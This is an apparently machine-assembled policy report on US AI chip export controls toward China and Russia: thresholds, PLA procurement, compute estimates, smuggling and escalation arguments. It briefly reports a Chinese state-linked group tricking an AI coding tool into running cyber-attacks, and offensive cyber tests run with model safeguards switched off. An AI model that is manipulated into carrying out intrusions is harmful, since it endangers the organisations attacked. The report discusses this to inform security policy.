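# Does the Risk of Military Escalation Justify AI Export Restrictions on China and Russia?

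## What do AI export restrictions on China and Russia cover?

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software, technology or services to certain countries or users. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit the computing power that Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) developers can obtain. Allied governments, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, also restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Russia is subject to the same American chip rules and, since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, to a much wider embargo.

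The official US reason for the restrictions is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, published its newest rule in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the uses of advanced AI that worry the US government: more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, attacks on networks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order changed the official term.) People who share these worries still disagree about whether the restrictions make a war between great powers more or less likely.

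### Why AI depends on chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition that many processors can share. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, in 2024, took about 31 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (a processor built to train or run large AI models). A single H100 would have needed about 3,500 years. Meta used up to 16,000 at once, enough to do the work in about 80 days. Running a finished model also takes chips, and the number needed grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks.

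Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the best-known ones, and AMD and Google design others. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. One of these, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Because the supply chain depends on so few companies, a few governments have unusual control over who gets computing power.

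Governments restrict four things along that chain. The most obvious is chips. They also restrict chipmaking equipment, because a country that could buy the machines freely could, with time and skill, make the chips itself. The third is remote access, which means using restricted chips over a network, usually by renting them in a data centre in another country. Remote access was a large gap in the American restrictions until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau held that selling cloud computing was not an export, a position it repeated in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

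AI models are the fourth item and so far the least important. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. A licence order in June 2026 again applied to models, and its commercial effects are discussed with the costs of the restrictions.

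### How American rules reach foreign goods

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so an ordinary ban on exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to products made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories all use American machines and design software, so in practice all of the most advanced chips meet this test. If the destination or user is restricted, the seller needs an American licence, even if the seller, factory and buyer are all foreign. A firm that ignores the rule risks penalties and losing its American suppliers.

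Whether a destination is restricted usually depends on whether it is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules add Macau by name. Restrictions also depend on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba counts as Chinese.

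### How the rules measure a chip

The American rules need a number that says how powerful a chip is, and they use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a plain count of operations would overstate the performance of chips tuned for short numbers. Multiplying the count by the bit length roughly corrects for this. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. It performs about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and speed gained by skipping zeros is excluded. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one applies.

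The figures below use Nvidia's and AMD's published speeds. The last column shows how many chips add up to 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | about 2,370 | about 5,070 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | about 570 |
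| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200, 72 to a rack) | 5,000 | about 40,000 | 300 |

Three hundred Blackwell chips fill a little over four racks. A later version of the rack has faster 4-bit arithmetic, so it takes between two and three racks to pass the threshold.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, which helps a good deal when a model is answering users. Regulators have therefore had to add separate limits for memory.

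### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, required licences for chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, and for the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection-speed test and relied on TPP, with 4,800 as the main limit, and on performance per square millimetre of chip. The new rule covered both products. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400.

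In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded the controls again, adding high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, but it exempted equipment from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that have their own controls.

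Policy then changed several times in 2025. In January, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers and required licences for chips almost everywhere. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April, it had told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence for China, which amounted to a ban, but it reversed that decision in July. In December, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's score.

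A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January turned that promise into law. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse such a licence, and they would now judge each application on its merits. The relaxation covers chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed, so it takes in the H200 and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X, and shuts out Blackwell. The conditions are heavy:

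- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to travel to the United States before reaching China, and they are subject to a 25 per cent tariff on the way.

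### Are H200 chips reaching China now?

As of the latest reports, in late November 2026, Nvidia was not shipping H200 chips to China. Sales had started slowly. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

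On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, shows that Nvidia needed approval from both governments. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Several large internet firms had received about 10,000 chips each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

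The American permission appears to remain in force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on Nvidia's exports to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Shipments were still halted on 25 November, when AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported that the incoming Congress was likely to press for tighter rules.

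### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written.

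Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres sharing work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting a customer's chips between connected buildings. A centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. American chips remain controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

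Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide case by case. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat.

A company renting 760 H100 chips, the最 limit, would need more than four and a half years to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, based on Meta's figure of 31 million chip-hours. That model was already old by late 2026. The limit therefore rules out training frontier models at any one site without a licence, but leaves room for adapting existing models and running them on a modest scale. Individual Chinese firms received 10,000 H200 chips each under American licences, about thirteen times the limit.

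The rule's other main provision targets diversion, in which restricted goods reach a forbidden destination or user through third parties. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files regular reports. Four days after the rule took effect, the US government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Officials suspected the Singapore cloud company of passing on Nvidia chips. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American system. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government abandoned it. Chinese state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance in chips.

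*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out a gap in the restrictions. A Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

### Two claims about escalation

Escalation is a move to a more dangerous level of conflict, whether from trade measures to coercion, from coercion to war, or from limited war to nuclear war. Supporters and critics of the restrictions both appeal to escalation, but they mean different things by it.

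Supporters of the restrictions argue that more computing power would give China or Russia better weapons, intelligence and cyber-attacks, and that a government with those advantages would be readier to threaten or attack its neighbours, or would do more damage if it did. This argument works only if the restrictions reduce the two countries' computing power, the loss weakens their armed forces, and weaker armed forces make their governments more cautious.

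Critics argue that the restrictions themselves create the danger. A government that loses access to a vital technology may retaliate with trade measures. It may also conclude that its position will only get worse, and that if war is coming, it would be better to fight soon. The second possibility is far more serious, but it requires stronger evidence because leaders would have to consider the loss of chips grave enough to risk a war and believe that war would improve their position.

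Both claims could be true, and both depend on how well the restrictions work. Controls that are easy to evade would do little to hold back the Chinese military and would give Chinese leaders little reason to fear decline, though they might still cause plenty of resentment. More effective controls would offer more protection and, if the critics are right, also be more provocative. So evidence of smuggling, for example, weakens the case for the restrictions but does not necessarily strengthen the argument that they lead to war.

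### Why China and Russia are different cases

China has a large chip industry, AI companies that train competitive models, and a market that Nvidia badly wants to sell to. It is also at peace with the United States. The controls on China still allow sales of ordinary chips and much other trade. They are meant to limit what China's armed forces could do in a war that may never happen. The most likely place for such a war is Taiwan, the island that China claims and where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips.

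The embargo on Russia is meant to weaken an army that is already fighting, and it covers both AI chips and the ordinary electronics that go into missiles and drones. Russia has no chip industry comparable to China's and was never a large customer for AI chips, so American sellers lose little business there. A finding about one country may therefore not apply to the other, and US policy already treats them differently. The January 2026 relaxation applies only to China and Macau, and an exporter who wants to use it must tell the government about any remote users in Russia.

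## How could denying computing power make a rival less dangerous?

Supporters of the restrictions rely on a chain of four claims:

1. With fewer AI chips, Chinese organisations train weaker models and make less use of the ones they have.
2. The Chinese armed forces therefore get worse weapons, intelligence and cyber tools.
3. The military balance then favours the United States and its allies more than it otherwise would.
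4. With that balance, war is less likely, or does less damage if it comes.

Researchers have good evidence that the Chinese military wants American chips and some evidence of what it wants them for. They have studied far less whether losing the chips would change a decision about war, and they have almost no evidence that it would.

### Why the restrictions cover all of China

Before October 2022, the US tried to keep AI chips from military customers in China while letting civilian customers buy them. China's policy of military-civil fusion made that difficult, because it encourages companies, universities and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, to share technology and work together on defence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that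 China's defence conglomerates have struggled to develop AI. The PLA therefore buys from ordinary companies. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes military requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms.

Gregory Allen, who worked on military AI at the Pentagon, made the case for a country-wide ban in *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, written during the Biden administration for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2017, Allen writes, the Pentagon began Project Maven to speed up its use of AI and found that its existing computers could not do the work. It had to build new infrastructure around AI chips, which took a significant share of a budget that eventually passed $250 million a year. The PLA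 started at about the same time and had the same problem, but no Chinese company made AI chips. Allen says China planned to buy American chips for the time being and develop its own replacements as soon as possible.

The October 2022 rules were meant to defeat both parts, banning advanced chips to counter the first and advanced chipmaking equipment to counter the second. They covered the whole country because the older ban on military customers had failed. By Allen's account, American companies obeyed that ban, but resellers inside China passed the chips on to them. Allen was still making the argument in December 2026, in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR titled *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

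One recent resale was to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The US government blacklisted it in 2001 and since 2019 has refused it licences in most circumstances. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that the university bought two H200 chips from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan in October 2026. The buyer was the management school, so the chips may have no military use, and Reuters found little information about where they came from. The case still bears on current policy, because since January 2026 the US government has been willing to license H200 sales to Chinese companies that promise to keep the chips from military users. That policy again relies on screening buyers, the method that Allen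 says failed before 2022.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses these requests to trace a supply network of 374 organisations. Costello did the study for WireScreen, a firm that analyses Chinese company records. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports more of the study's counts. The table compares the study with four other reviews.

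| Review | Records | Period | What it found about American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET contracts, in CSIS | 21,088 contracts | April to November 2020 | Every purchase of AI chips specified American products |
| WireScreen records, in The Wire China | More than 3,800 tenders | 2019 to 2025 | 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023 and 2024 | Requests for Nvidia and AMD chips, and for AI models trained on American hardware |
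| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents | 2023 to 2026 | Hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware |
| Reuters records, in AsiaOne | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | Universities and institutes, several close to the defence industry, buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips |

These tenders mostly record demand. They do not prove that any chips arrived, and they omit classified purchases. In The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), John Costello said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. His claim goes further than the tenders support, but there is some outside evidence for it. In 2022 the Chinese company Sitonholy, then a top-tier Nvidia partner, won a contract to supply processors to a PLA cyber unit. Two years later the US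 Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

The PLA seems to depend on American chips less than it did in 2020. Many recent requests require Chinese technology, and the military has given contracts to companies that use Huawei's AI chips. But PLA units were still asking for Nvidia products by name in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's view that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips.

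The restrictions have made these purchases harder. After the 2022 and 2023 rules, one of the main research institutes of the PLA's Cyberspace Force could not complete some orders for American hardware and had to advertise them again in another form. Military buyers also lowered some technical requirements and turned to shell companies and rented servers. Costello estimates the buyers took about a year to adapt.

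### Military use of civilian models

The PLA can also benefit from American chips that it never acquires. It can get the chips itself, usually through third-party distributors, or it can adopt AI models that Chinese companies have trained on them, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), an essay for Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

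A good deal of evidence supports the second route. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, appears repeatedly in the CSET documents. In August 2025 one PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". People linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit have also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading AI developer, several times, most recently in August 2026, according to a congressional report described in ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*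 (2026), but it is not known what they discussed.

McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's commercial AI companies will also slow the PLA, because those companies build the country's most capable models and the PLA uses them. This is a better argument for country-wide restrictions than anything in the purchasing records. It would hold even if sellers could screen out every military buyer, because the buyer is a genuine civilian company whose models the PLA uses later.

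One way round a chip shortage, however, is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports on a Reuters review in August 2026 of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one of them, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, chip restrictions have a large gap as long as Chinese developers can query those models. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, so it only narrows the difference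 between Chinese and American models.

### Which military uses need restricted chips?

Missiles and drones need the least computing power. A guidance computer has to fit in a small space and run on little electricity, while a single H100 can draw 700 watts, so military developers try to make their models smaller. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model until it could run on a drone, where it analysed live video and supported targeting even when communications were down. Bresnick, who favours tighter restrictions, accepts that many computer-vision tasks do not need advanced chips.

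Designing a missile takes more computing than guiding one. Engineers use AI chips to simulate airflow around hypersonic missiles and the behaviour of nuclear weapons, and Allen cites a Wall Street Journal review that found China's top nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought American chips. But the requests on record are small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Engineers have also long run simulations on older hardware, and China built its first nuclear warheads decades before AI chips existed. A chip shortage would probably slow improvements to weapons by making simulations slower or coarser.

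Intelligence and command systems need even more computing power, because the work grows with the number of sensors and users. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for software to combine news, satellite data and military reports, to suggest targets, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Some of the heaviest demands were for maritime systems. To detect a submarine as an anomaly, a navy first has to know what the ocean normally sounds like and how its temperature and salt content vary. The PLA wanted so much of this data that it also requested storage and computing power to handle it.

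Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, need the most computing power, and their most important military use so far is in cyber operations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reviews the evidence. In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and broke into a small number of the targets. Restrictions on chips did not stop the hackers, because they tricked an American model into helping them. But relying on an American product exposed them to detection by the company that ran it.

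A comparison from July 2026 suggests that hackers would be less effective using a Chinese AI model than the best American ones. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best American models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same performance. They did not test whether a shortage of chips caused the gap.

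Running such a model is much easier than training it. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights for anyone to download. Stored at four bits each, the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of ten H200s, so a PLA unit could run a copy on two ordinary eight-chip servers. Restrictions can do little to prevent that, but they have more influence over how good the next model is and how many copies China can run at once.

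### Do armies need so few chips that denial is pointless?

Nvidia argues that the Chinese military doesn't need its products. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than appear in the WireScreen data, and that China has enough domestic chips for every military application "with millions to spare". Rizzo is right about the numbers in the tenders. The purchases and rentals that Reuters found at Northwestern Polytechnical in 2026 come to at least 58 chips, counting each contract separately, and no export control can reliably stop so few chips from crossing a border.

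Supporters have two answers. The first is that China has a limited supply of advanced chips, so any that the PLA takes are unavailable to companies and laboratories. The second is that these purchases are experiments. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. In a war, the PLA would want to run the successful systems widely and continuously.

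Both answers are weaker than they look, because only very large uses, such as training a frontier model or running many thousands of hacking agents at once, would force the PLA to make serious choices. If a thousand PLA units each needed an eight-chip server, they would use 8,000 chips in total, fewer than the 10,000 H200s that individual Chinese internet companies received under American licences in 2026. If chips did run short, the government could take them from civilian data centres, and the shortage would fall on shopping apps and AI companies.

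Restrictions are therefore unlikely to leave the PLA short of chips in a war, but it may enter the war with worse software because the companies that supply its models had less computing power in the years before. This effect is indirect and hard to measure, but smuggling a few hundred chips does not cancel it, because it depends on the total computing power available to Chinese developers.

### Would a weaker Chinese military mean less war?

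In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would rely heavily on submarines that are hard to find and on satellites that guide ships, aircraft and missiles. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was particularly interested in using AI to counter both. If the PLA succeeded, American forces would face greater risks in coming to Taiwan's aid, and Chinese leaders might become more confident of winning.

It is not known whether this effort is succeeding. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests had produced working systems, and found none for major weapons. Ships, missiles, factories and training also affect the balance, and computing power may not be the main limit on China's use of AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China gains a separate advantage from using AI across its huge manufacturing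 sector. Factories produce data that improve industrial AI, and open models let factories do this with fewer advanced chips. Restrictions on training would not prevent this.

A better balance also does not always prevent war. Suppose that Chinese leaders would attack Taiwan only if they put their chance of success above 60 per cent. If better AI would raise their estimate from 55 to 65 per cent, denying it to them prevents a war. If their estimate without it were 30 or 80 per cent, the same ten-point increase would not change their decision. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows the actual estimate or threshold. The calculation also leaves out the critics' point that leaders who expect decline may attack sooner.

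AI could also affect the decision to use force. The PLA wants software to advise commanders partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. If that distrust now makes Chinese leaders cautious, better software could remove a reason for restraint. Probasco and colleagues worry instead that commanders will rely too much on such systems and misread a crisis. Restrictions might reduce that risk by delaying the software, or increase it by leaving the PLA with a less accurate version. The evidence does not show which is more likely.

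Restrictions could make a war less destructive even if they do not prevent it. If China's military had weaker hacking tools, it might do less harm to power grids and hospitals. But an attacker too weak to win quickly may fight for longer, and long wars can kill more people than short ones. The claim that restrictions reduce damage is therefore more convincing for cyber-attacks than for a war as a whole.

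### Why does timing matter?

Chip restrictions are temporary because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. They help most after AI becomes important in war and before China can produce enough of those chips. If AI transforms warfare in 2028 and China becomes self-sufficient in 2033, the restrictions matter for five years. If AI doesn't transform warfare until 2036, the restrictions will have lost money and goodwill without producing any battlefield advantage.

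The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the disagreement to when transformative AI arrives. If it is two or three years away, the restrictions could limit China's ability to use it on a large scale. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the restrictions will have sped up its efforts. Allen and Bresnick reject the claim that the restrictions speed China up. China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014 and made replacing imports a national goal in 2015, years before the American rules. Bresnick thinks China is already pursuing self-sufficiency as hard as it can and buys foreign chips only to keep up in the meantime, so strict controls would now slow Chinese AI while adding little to that effort.

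Estimates of how long the restrictions can last differ widely. Allen wrote that Chinese makers of chip equipment were more than fifteen years behind and that China "could spend a trillion dollars and still fail". In May 2026 Huawei said a new advance would let it make cutting-edge chips within five years. Huawei has an interest in sounding confident, but even if it missed that target by several years, China would become self-sufficient in the 2030s.

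AI already matters in cyber operations, so denying computing power has the best chance of a military benefit there now. Elsewhere, the PLA may not be ready to use the computing power it could buy. The Pentagon judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for "intelligentized warfare", according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. While organisation and training are holding the PLA back, denying it chips does less to weaken it.

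Bresnick calls export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". Bresnick wants the US military to use that time to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance, prepare for countries to spread AI-made disinformation and manipulate data to counter decision software, and adopt useful AI faster.

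## Have the restrictions reduced China's computing power?

Chip restrictions can gain time only if they leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. In 2026 China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the United States had more than seven tenths. The restrictions probably explain a good part of that gap, even though many restricted chips have still reached China. But American companies also spend far more on chips than Chinese companies do, and would be ahead without the restrictions.

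### How much computing power does each country have?

To compare chips, researchers usually convert them into H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses this measure but cautions that speed alone is incomplete. Memory, software and the connections between chips also affect how much useful work a chip does.

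Most of the available estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China made itself. Epoch estimates these shares from customs records, which are unusually informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they were weaker.

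Epoch AI also has a lower figure. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That estimate is based on chip sales and company disclosures and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at about 3 per cent of the world total. Adding them brings China's share to about 8 per cent, which closes most of the gap with the higher figure. On those figures, China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled.

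The Chinese government's figures are in the same range as Epoch's estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, or 788 billion billion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a forecast of 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. The forecast is equivalent to the 16-bit computing power of about 1.05 million H100s. Epoch's count for the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, is about 1.2 million.

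Other writers put the American lead at five to ten times. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), says seven. Many of these figures draw on Epoch's data, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also warn that counts of known Chinese computing systems are lower bounds, since they include only systems that researchers have verified.

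Satellite photographs offer a partly separate check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would fill them. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had more than half as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

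### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's newest ones. Epoch AI's report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates what Huawei can produce given the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The table gives its central estimates.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
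| H100 equivalents produced | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Trillion 4-bit operations per second, best chip compared | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed of that chip, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at most within Epoch's range of uncertainty. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations reaches a similar figure for 2026 and expects it to fall to about 2 per cent in 2027. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Baidu, add to China's output, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

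Even the 4 per cent depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The processors have often been made abroad too. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC made over three million advanced chip dies for Chinese AI efforts, some of them in breach of American rules.

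Epoch warns that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This slightly understates what China can do alone, because half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can already supply in quantity. Including those, the chips with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

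The restrictions on chipmaking equipment have limited the chips China can make. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch doesn't expect China to build its own until after 2030. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon in each package, but larger packages fail more often in production. Huawei's best 2026 chip has about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

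Huawei competes better at running models, where memory speed matters more, because its best chip offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. Huawei also connects up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with Nvidia's 72, although congestion can slow data travelling between distant chips. Huawei's software is a more serious weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, but couldn't complete the training and went back to Nvidia.

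### How much computing power leaks through?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that, "regretfully", he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Since Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens, the dispute is about its scale.

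Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, then allowed for undetected cases. It also separately estimated the volume handled by sellers of smuggled chips inside China. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000.

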